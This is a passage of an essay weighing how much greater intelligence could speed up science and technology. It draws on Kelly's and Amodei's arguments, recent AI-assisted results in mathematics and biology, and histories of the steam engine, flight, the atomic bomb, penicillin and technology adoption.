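Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, he quotes a scenario much like the end of Yudkowsky's story. In that scenario, a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and within days has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears. He thinks no machine could find out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Like Mukunda, he points out that experiments on living things take time, however fast anyone thinks.

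Part of the scenario has since come true. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's folded shape, and its developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Self-building nanotechnology has not followed in the years since. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but protein folding was evidently not the only obstacle.

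Kelly does overstate his case. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, but Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using old observations. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another version of the argument on The Technium, he lists creativity, data and experience as things that intelligence leaves out. Most people would count creativity as part of intelligence, and a machine without it would probably not qualify as generally intelligent.

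He also accepts that a very intelligent machine would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how many experiments such a machine would need and how long they would take. Suppose a biology project goes through ten rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and four weeks of growing cells.

| Who does the thinking | Rounds | Thinking per round | Experiment per round | Total |
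|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 80 weeks |
| A machine 100 times as fast | 10 | 0.04 weeks | 4 weeks | 40.4 weeks |
| The same machine, with better experiments | 5 | 0.04 weeks | 4 weeks | 20.2 weeks |
| The same machine, with much better experiments | 2 | 0.04 weeks | 4 weeks | 8.1 weeks |

Faster thought alone only doubles the pace, as Kelly would expect. To finish ten times sooner, the machine also has to choose its experiments so well that it learns as much from two as it otherwise would from ten. That is roughly what Yudkowsky's efficient use of evidence would mean in a laboratory. The number of rounds can probably fall much further for some problems than for others.

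### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence is an attempt to replace this quarrel with estimates for particular fields. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware take a certain time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
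- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until a forecast is useless, however clever the forecaster.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
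- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Chaos makes some of these limits hard to overcome. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Even that gain would require better instruments, and better reasoning about the old measurements would add less.

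Only the limits set by physical law are absolute. Amodei suggests that intelligent machines might get around others by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, designing a bigger accelerator or helping to reform clinical trials.

He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come earlier. His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA it comes from, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

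The example is more mixed than he suggests. In 2005, Francisco Mojica and others worked out what that DNA was probably for, largely by comparing it with sequences in databases, so a cleverer reader might have worked it out sooner. But the databases had to contain the matching viral sequences, and biologists still needed experiments to identify the molecules that do the cutting. It is also unclear how much repeated success reflects skill, since a famous laboratory attracts money and good students.

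His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years follows from the tenfold figure. He says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although over a decade the two rates are the same. The longer period matters because it leaves time for unavoidable delays, after which many projects can run in parallel. A single year is too short for this.

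Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him, since a simple trial with the usual standards of accuracy needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Fewer patients are quicker to recruit, but doctors may still have to follow them for years to find out whether the benefit lasts. He accepts that this is a particular problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes for chemical signs of ageing that would change sooner.

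Several readers who replied to Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong thought he had made the limits too firm. They said he gave no reason why AI would stay only a little smarter than the best people, and they doubted that anyone could rule out ways around the limits once machines had thought about a problem more than all of civilisation has. One suggested that humanoid robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that the extra intelligence will matter less as other things run short. Neither side could point to a machine that intelligent. The results of 2025 and 2026 come from weaker systems, but they show which fields a reasoner can advance mostly by itself.

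### Mathematics

Mathematics depends on the outside world less than any other field, because a proof can be checked without an experiment. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or a machine writes out an argument in full logical detail. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small core program then checks the chain of logic for gaps. Programmers have written versions of this core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. An AI can therefore make thousands of bad guesses and reject them quickly, using almost no resources.

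The Navier–Stokes result mentioned earlier was a large-scale test of this. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under the standard equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had proved it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while the enormous forces inside it cancel out. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which two of the official versions of the problem allow.

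The system did much of the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 AI agents first spent 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Some 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. A person reading eight hours a day would need more than 2,000 years to read that much text. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it.

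People chose the problem, built the system and paid for the computing. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Port puts the cost at $10 million or more and reports that mathematicians coordinated the run without acting as experts on the subject. The agents could run code and consult stored material from the internet.

The agents started from a field that was already close to an answer. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next famous problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related equations, with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI began its run after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Willison recounts that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained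 the model on drafts he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but says he got no answer about training. It is therefore hard to say how far the agents got by themselves.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven such problems. On 11 September, it wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Mathematicians whom NPR interviewed believed that the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. By December, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people had still not verified it as confidently as they had the Riemann proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a separate paper on 20 November, claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force. Their proof depends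 on a numerical certificate, which they had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) covered the paper that month.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge released on the same day, is more secure. The hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

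This was more of a partnership than OpenAI's run. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered. The collaboration lasted about six weeks, according to Port.

Reasoning without new observations can achieve a great deal in mathematics, provided that the machine starts with what earlier mathematicians wrote down. It is less certain that people can use the results. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute asks for human understanding as well as correctness. This partly reflects what mathematicians value, but understanding also affects technology. Engineers were designing aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations long before anyone knew whether the equations could break down, but Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding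 could lead to better models of turbulence and lift. A proof that nobody can follow is unlikely to provide that understanding soon.

In October 2026, OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts by the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with machine-checked Lean proofs. The others are unconfirmed, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned they could contain errors. If an expert needed a week to understand each manuscript, all 722 would take about 14 years. Other machines could do some of that reading, but somebody would still have to decide which results were worth using.

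### Biology

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. To test a model's prediction that a drug will shrink a tumour, researchers have to give the drug to cells, then animals, then people.

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a kind of tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues first described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), and *Nature* has since published their work. In the best-known test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria reach so many species. Two days later, its top-ranked answer was that they borrow tails from a range of viruses to get into new hosts. The Imperial team had spent years reaching the same conclusion and had not yet published it.

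The comparison slightly overstates what the system did, because the team had already chosen a good question and had included in the prompt its own 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything was already published, but in different bits, which makes the result very similar to Swanson's. People also knew that the top-ranked answer was right only because the Imperial team had done the experiments. In a second test, the system suggested drugs for liver scarring, and researchers at Stanford found that some of them worked on miniature livers grown from human cells. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that these drugs were already well known to act against scarring.

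Credit is harder to divide in a more recent case. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true if Claude found something in the data that the group had missed. Even then, any estimate of how long the discovery took should include the group's four years of laboratory work.

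Drugs take the longest to test. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is probably the most advanced drug for which AI both picked the target and designed the molecule. Insilico says it went from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months. Testing in people has taken longer. Human trials had begun by early 2022, and Xu, Ren and colleagues published second-stage results in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its main purpose was to check safety.

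Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but the pattern is consistent with Amodei's limits. Chemists have a lot of data from which a model can learn what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, but far less on whether blocking a given protein will make a sick person better.

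A few drugs have gone further. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in phase 3, the large trials that come before approval. Its designers relied heavily on computer simulations of how molecules bind, along with machine learning, so it is debatable whether the drug counts as AI-designed. It also acts on the same protein as a psoriasis drug that was already approved, so people had already shown that the target mattered.

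### Simulation and automated laboratories

People who expect rapid progress can reasonably reply that machines will also make experiments faster, for example by simulating them. Boeing reportedly tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009, because computers could eliminate most of the bad designs.

Simulation works so well for wings because engineers know the equations for air. Nobody has such equations for a whole human body, so researchers have to train a model of one on measurements. AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had worked out one at a time over half a century. Kelly also objects that people must test a simulation against the real thing before they can trust it, and that the real thing runs at its own speed. This is true of a new simulation,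 but once people trust it, they need less testing and can run it millions of times, as they now do with AlphaFold.

The other way is to have robots do the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins using the contents of broken-open cells. The model designed the mixtures, robots tested them and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and helped to improve the procedure.

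That is an average of about 6,000 experiments a round, far more than a person could do by hand, but the number of rounds was ordinary. Robots mostly let a laboratory try more things at once, which helps when a problem, like this one, has thousands of possible answers and a quick test for each.

In materials science, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that their A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work, with AI choosing the recipes. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders, but in many cases the software had apparently misread the X-ray patterns that show what a powder contains. Such errors limit the value of a fast laboratory, but better reasoning might fix them.

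High throughput was already possible by 2009, when King, Rowland and colleagues described Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University that could start more than 1,000 yeast experiments a day, although each took up to five days to finish. Robots like Adam have not transformed biology. A follower of Kelly could say that running many experiments is not enough when each must wait for cells to grow. A follower of Yudkowsky could answer that Adam was poor at selecting experiments worth doing, and that a much better mind would have learned more with the same robot. Ginkgo's laboratory offers some support for the second view, but only on a problem where experiments gave results quickly. Neither system would help much in testing a drug whose benefits take ten years to appear.

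## What past inventions waited for

AI systems have not yet taken a discovery from an idea to a technology in general use, but the histories of older inventions that got that far can show what held them up. Nearly all of them depended on earlier inventions. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies, each descending from something earlier, usually another technology. An inventor may therefore have to wait for a part that nobody can make yet. She may also lack a crucial fact or a paying customer, or nobody may have thought of the idea. A very intelligent machine would help much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

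### The steam engine

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow metal ball that spun as steam escaped through two bent pipes. It was inefficient and produced very little turning force, according to analyses collected in The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long*. Such a device wastes most of its steam unless it spins far faster than ancient bearings would have allowed, so a bigger one would not have helped much.

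The engines that later pumped out mines relied on the weight of the air. In Italy in the 1640s, Evangelista Torricelli showed that the atmosphere presses down hard enough to hold up a column of mercury about 76 centimetres high. In the 1650s, Otto von Guericke of Magdeburg pumped the air out of a cylinder, and the atmosphere drove the piston in against the pull of a team of men. In 1690, the French physicist Denis Papin found that he could make a similar vacuum without a pump, by filling a small cylinder with steam and letting the steam cool.

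Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had a full-size engine working by 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. The air above pushed the piston down, which raised a pump rod at the other end of a beam. Air presses on every square centimetre with about 10 newtons, so with a perfect vacuum beneath the piston, whose area was roughly 2,200 square centimetres, the air would have pushed down with the weight of more than 2 tonnes. The real vacuum was far from perfect, but the force was enough to drain a mine.

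Some fifty years later, James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine and noticed how much steam went into reheating the cylinder after each spray of water. In 1765, he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His first full-size commercial engines did not start work until 1776, partly because his first backer went bankrupt and partly because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. Newcomen had sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water, but Watt could not do the same because the water would have cooled his cylinder.

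John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who also made cannon, solved the problem with a boring machine that supported its cutting bar at both ends. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch-wide cylinder from Wilkinson was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling.

A cleverer engineer might have thought of the separate condenser decades before Watt, since it required no new material. She would then have needed to invent Wilkinson's boring machine too. She probably could have, because it was largely a better arrangement of familiar parts, but she would still have had to find a foundry, build the machine and correct its faults.

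#### Knowing why, knowing how and having a reason to build

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, which is knowing why something works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to do it. People can know a good deal about how to do something and very little about why it works. Nicolas Appert, for example, was preserving food in sealed, heated containers half a century before Louis Pasteur explained that heat kills the microbes that spoil food. Mokyr argues that techniques like this tend to stop improving, because nobody can predict which changes will help. In his view, progress continued after the Industrial Revolution because the two kinds of knowledge had begun to support each other.

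Steam power fits this fairly well. Newcomen's engine used what experimenters had learned about air pressure, although nobody knows how much of their work he had read. But Watt's engines had been in use for nearly fifty years when Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of heat engines in 1824. If Mokyr is right, a machine that could work out why existing techniques succeed might restart progress in many that have stalled.

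Robert Allen, another economic historian, puts more weight on prices. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that British employers faced high wages and cheap coal, so replacing workers with coal-burning machines was profitable in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each year an engine replaces labour worth £600, costs £150 in repairs and interest, and burns 500 tonnes of coal.

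| Engine and place | Labour saved | Coal bill | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's, at a coal mine (£0.20 a tonne) | £600 | £100 | £350 |
| The same, where wages are half as high | £300 | £100 | £50 |
| Newcomen's, in a distant city (£1 a tonne) | £600 | £500 | −£50 |
| Watt's, in the same city, with a third of the coal | £600 | £167 | £283 |

On this account, an engineer in a country with cheap labour and expensive fuel could have had perfect plans for Newcomen's engine but no reason to build it. Historians dispute the wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers took home 20 to 30% less than the records suggest, because contractors kept part of the recorded rate. The low price of coal at English mines is much less controversial.

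Watt's row in the table partly counters Allen's argument. Watt's better design made the engine worth using in places without cheap coal, so ingenuity partly made up for the lack of it. But he was improving an engine that already had customers because coal was cheap where they used it.

### Powered flight

The Englishman George Cayley described the main parts of an aeroplane in 1809: a fixed wing for lift, a separate source of thrust and a tail for steering. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* uses the aeroplane as an example of an invention that had to wait for a component, the internal combustion engine. Light petrol engines existed by 1903, when two American teams tried to fly.

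Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896. With $50,000 from the War Department, he then built a larger version with an excellent 52-horsepower engine. But the larger machine was structurally weak, and its pilot had never flown even a glider. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December.

Nine days later, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew four times in North Carolina, on a 12-horsepower engine and a total budget of about $1,000. They had started with gliders, because they thought the hardest problem was controlling an aircraft in the air. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had expected. Engineers at the time calculated lift as

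L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant. The usual value of k was 0.005, from eighteenth-century measurements. The Wrights concluded that it was really about 0.0033, which reduced the predicted lift by a third. The rest of the shortfall came mostly from using a published table of C for a wing with a different shape from the one it described.

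In late 1901, the Wright brothers built a wooden wind tunnel about 1.8 metres long, with a fan at one end and a balance made partly from bicycle spokes. Over a couple of months, they tested some 200 small wing shapes and found that long, narrow wings worked much better than the short, broad ones they had been using. In 1902, they made hundreds of glides with the new wings and learned to fly in the process.

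Langley had already measured a nearly correct value of k, the pressure coefficient in the lift equation, and he had the better engine. The Wrights did better because they chose better problems and found a very cheap way to run experiments on them. This is decent evidence that good judgement can be the limiting factor once the necessary parts exist. Their judgement may not have saved much time, though, since Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, in a much less controllable machine. And without an engine, even the Wrights could only have glided.

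### The atomic bomb

Physicists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The science was difficult, but it took a small share of the Manhattan Project's spending. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the project's costs to the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
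|---|---|---|
| K-25 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12 uranium plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 199 | 11% |
| Plutonium production, Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Almost three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending apparently went on building facilities, and the rest on running them. About 130,000 people worked on the project, and a staffing chart on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), shows at most a couple of thousand of them at Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory there, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to make the bomb but could not have made it alone.

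The uranium bomb was ready by about May 1945 except for its uranium, which did not all arrive until late July. For those last months, the limiting factor was the output of the Oak Ridge plants. The plutonium bomb, by contrast, also had a design problem in 1944, when physicists discovered that plutonium from a reactor would go off too early in the simple design they had planned. They had to invent a much harder one. Thought and material were both scarce at that point, and a shortage of either could have delayed the test.

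Wellerstein thinks the German programme failed mainly because it never grew from a laboratory effort into an industrial one. German physicists made some mistakes, but he thinks their understanding was not very far behind.

A better theorist might have saved some of the money. The Americans built several kinds of uranium plant at once, partly because they could not tell which would work, and that uncertainty in effect cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Even with perfect foresight, they would have had to build at least one plant and run it long enough to separate the uranium.

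### Penicillin

In September 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed in London that a mould contaminating one of his dishes was killing the bacteria around it. He named the active substance penicillin and published a paper in 1929. Penicillin broke down easily, and neither he nor the chemists who tried could purify it. He also never ran the obvious test of infecting mice to see whether penicillin cured them.

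Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, found Fleming's paper about ten years later while reading about natural substances that kill bacteria. He and Howard Florey, who led the laboratory, took up the problem with a team that included the biochemist Norman Heatley. In May 1940, they gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them. By the next morning, only the treated mice were alive.

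Much of that first delay looks avoidable. Purifying penicillin was difficult, but for most of the decade the work lacked a capable team that had read the paper and thought the problem worth pursuing. A machine that read every journal in 1930 might well have flagged the paper, as Swanson did with fish oil, and proposed the mouse test. The Roots of Progress, however, describes a gap of more than ten years between such a discovery and a drug as normal.

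The second delay was harder to avoid. In February 1941, the Oxford team gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, and the team recovered penicillin from his urine to reuse, but the supply ran out and he died. The mould grew in shallow layers and produced tiny amounts of the drug.

Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States that summer. Government scientists in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould yielded far more penicillin when they fed it corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. The best mould they found in their search for better ones came from a rotting melon in a local market. Companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks of stirred, aerated liquid. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945, over 300 times as much in two years.

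Greater intelligence might have led penicillin researchers to deep tanks sooner, but they could not have worked out by reasoning alone which melon carried a high-yielding mould. They had to collect samples and measure how much penicillin each one produced. They then needed steel tanks, sterile air and factories, which wartime governments were unusually willing to pay for.

### Inventions that several people made at once

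Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently, which suggests that the timing of an invention depends more on its prerequisites than on individual genius. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made at about the same time. They counted six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway (quoted in Kelly, 2010), and suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once trains and electric motors both existed.

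Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, states the idea more carefully, arguing that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger hypothesis from two years earlier, that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple one, so the discoveries that need special explanation are those made by only one person. Henry Cavendish left many of his eighteenth-century discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them independently.

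Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies come from two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions are often accidents. Fleming's discovery of penicillin in a contaminated dish would be a good example of such an accident.

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, tried to measure how often different people independently pursue the same invention, since lists of famous coincidences do not show this. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. In 105 cases, he found a second plausible description or serious attempt, and in 72 a second success or near-success. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter had to use his own judgement about which efforts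 were independent.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds much lower rates for ordinary research. About 2 to 3% of scientific papers have a simultaneous rival, and legal disputes suggest that the figure for American patents is about 0.02%. If somebody dropped a research idea and the chance of anyone else publishing it were 3% a year, it would have a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of remaining unpublished after twenty years. Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States, who had limited contact during the Cold War, developed some fields quite differently. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and found that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

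The two sets of figures are compatible if important problems attract many researchers and most problems attract very few. The dates of the great inventions would then depend mainly on when their prerequisites became available, while many smaller findings would depend on whether anybody looked for them.

Even among the great inventions, duplication leaves room for luck. Suppose that successes occur at random, with an average of m independent successes for each possible invention before news of the first one spreads. The chance of no success is e^(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). Among the inventions that somebody did make, the share with two or more successes is therefore

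(1 − e^(−m) − m × e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m))

Potter's 72 out of 190 is 38%, which gives an m of about 0.9. The chance that nobody would have succeeded is then e^(−0.9), or about 41%. Doubling the number of attempts would reduce it to about 17%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real inventions differ in difficulty and in how many people pursue them. Still, frequent simultaneous invention is consistent with many missed opportunities, and more researchers, human or machine, would catch some of them.

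### Inventions that came late

Some inventions seem to have appeared long after people could have made them. If so, probably nobody had thought of them sooner, and a tireless machine inventor might find many more.

The flying shuttle is perhaps the clearest case. Crawford (2019) quotes the historian Anton Howes on John Kay, who introduced the flying shuttle in England in 1733. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for thousands of years, and Kay added little more than some wood and string. He needed no science, and he had no special incentive either, since competitors copied his patent and angry weavers drove him out of the country. Howes thinks people often fail to innovate simply because it never occurs to them.

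Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, began with the bicycle. Inventors had been thinking about human-powered vehicles since at least the early 1400s, but for centuries they designed heavy four-wheeled carriages. In 1817, the German baron Karl von Drais built a two-wheeled wooden machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way*, he rode it nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour. A medieval carpenter could probably have made something similar.

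A practical bicycle needed good chains, light metal frames and rubber, all of which depended on nineteenth-century manufacturing. Makers attached pedals to the front wheel in the 1860s, then enlarged that wheel to carry the rider further with each turn, which made falls more dangerous. John Starley's successful chain-driven model came out in 1885, and John Dunlop's air-filled tyres followed in 1888. Crawford originally gave most weight to economic and cultural causes, such as whether a society had enough wealth to support inventors. In his later essay for The Roots of Progress, he says the bicycle's timing no longer surprises him, because materials, manufacturing and market size explain it fairly well.

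The wheelbarrow needed less, yet Low-tech Magazine (2011) says it appeared at least 2,000 years after the cart, with extensive Chinese records from the second century AD and firm European evidence only from the early thirteenth century. But the Greeks may have had it much earlier. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Salute to the Wheel* dates it to classical Greece, between the sixth and fourth centuries BC, and says it could pay for itself in three or four days of saved labour. Lienhard (1990) credited China in a radio talk, then added a correction after a listener sent him evidence of Greek and Roman use.

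If the Greeks did have wheelbarrows, medieval Europe was slow to adopt or recover an existing invention. A machine could have helped by retrieving the historical record, without inventing anything.

Potter has since used Claude to look for late inventions more systematically. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most of the inventions he considered could not have come much earlier, but a few could. Its own suggestions for late inventions include the randomised clinical trial, which in its simplest form requires patients, a coin to toss and careful records.

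### The wait for adoption

Once an invention works, people still have to adopt it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. The motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and did not pass half until about 1920.

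A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts from the shaft drove all the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft and belts. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. But that meant redesigning the factory, and few owners wanted to abandon a building that still had years of use left. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s.

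Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. This average covers only the time until a technology arrives in a country, and most people there may not use it until much later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to scale up.

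Consumers have adopted AI much faster than that. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by August 2025 about 55% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, according to surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Firms have been slower. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach half in early 2031, although adoption often speeds up partway through.

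The two percentages measure different things. A small shop counts as much as a bank in the share of firms, and many employees use AI on their own initiative. But a firm can also count as using AI without changing how it works. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reorganisation is the slow part, and it resembles the stage when factory owners had bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts.

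#### Machines that help with their own adoption

One reply is that a generally intelligent machine, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign the factory around itself. Today, a firm that wants to use AI for its accounts has to connect it to old software, check its work and train the staff. A machine as good as people at office work could write the connecting software, read the firm's files and answer the staff's questions. Firms hire new employees without redesigning the office, and might be able to adopt such a machine in much the same way.

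New firms could move faster still, because they have no existing operations to convert. Somebody building a factory in 1915 could give every machine its own motor from the start, just as somebody starting a company now can organise it around AI agents. Where newcomers can easily win customers, established firms have to do the same or shrink.

This reply is strong for office work and weaker where adoption means replacing buildings and equipment. If factories last 30 years and owners rebuild them only when they wear out, a thirtieth of them changes each year, and half have changed after 15 years. An owner has reason to scrap a working factory early only if building and running a new one would cost less than just running the old one. Machine designers might achieve savings that large in some industries, but somebody would still have to build the replacements.

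Getting permission to use an invention can also take time. A machine could complete the paperwork for a new drug in an afternoon, but the regulator would still want trial results, and doctors and patients would have to decide whether to trust the results. Machines might help people decide sooner, although people may reasonably be slow to accept a machine's assurance that it is safe to rely on.

### The limits of case histories

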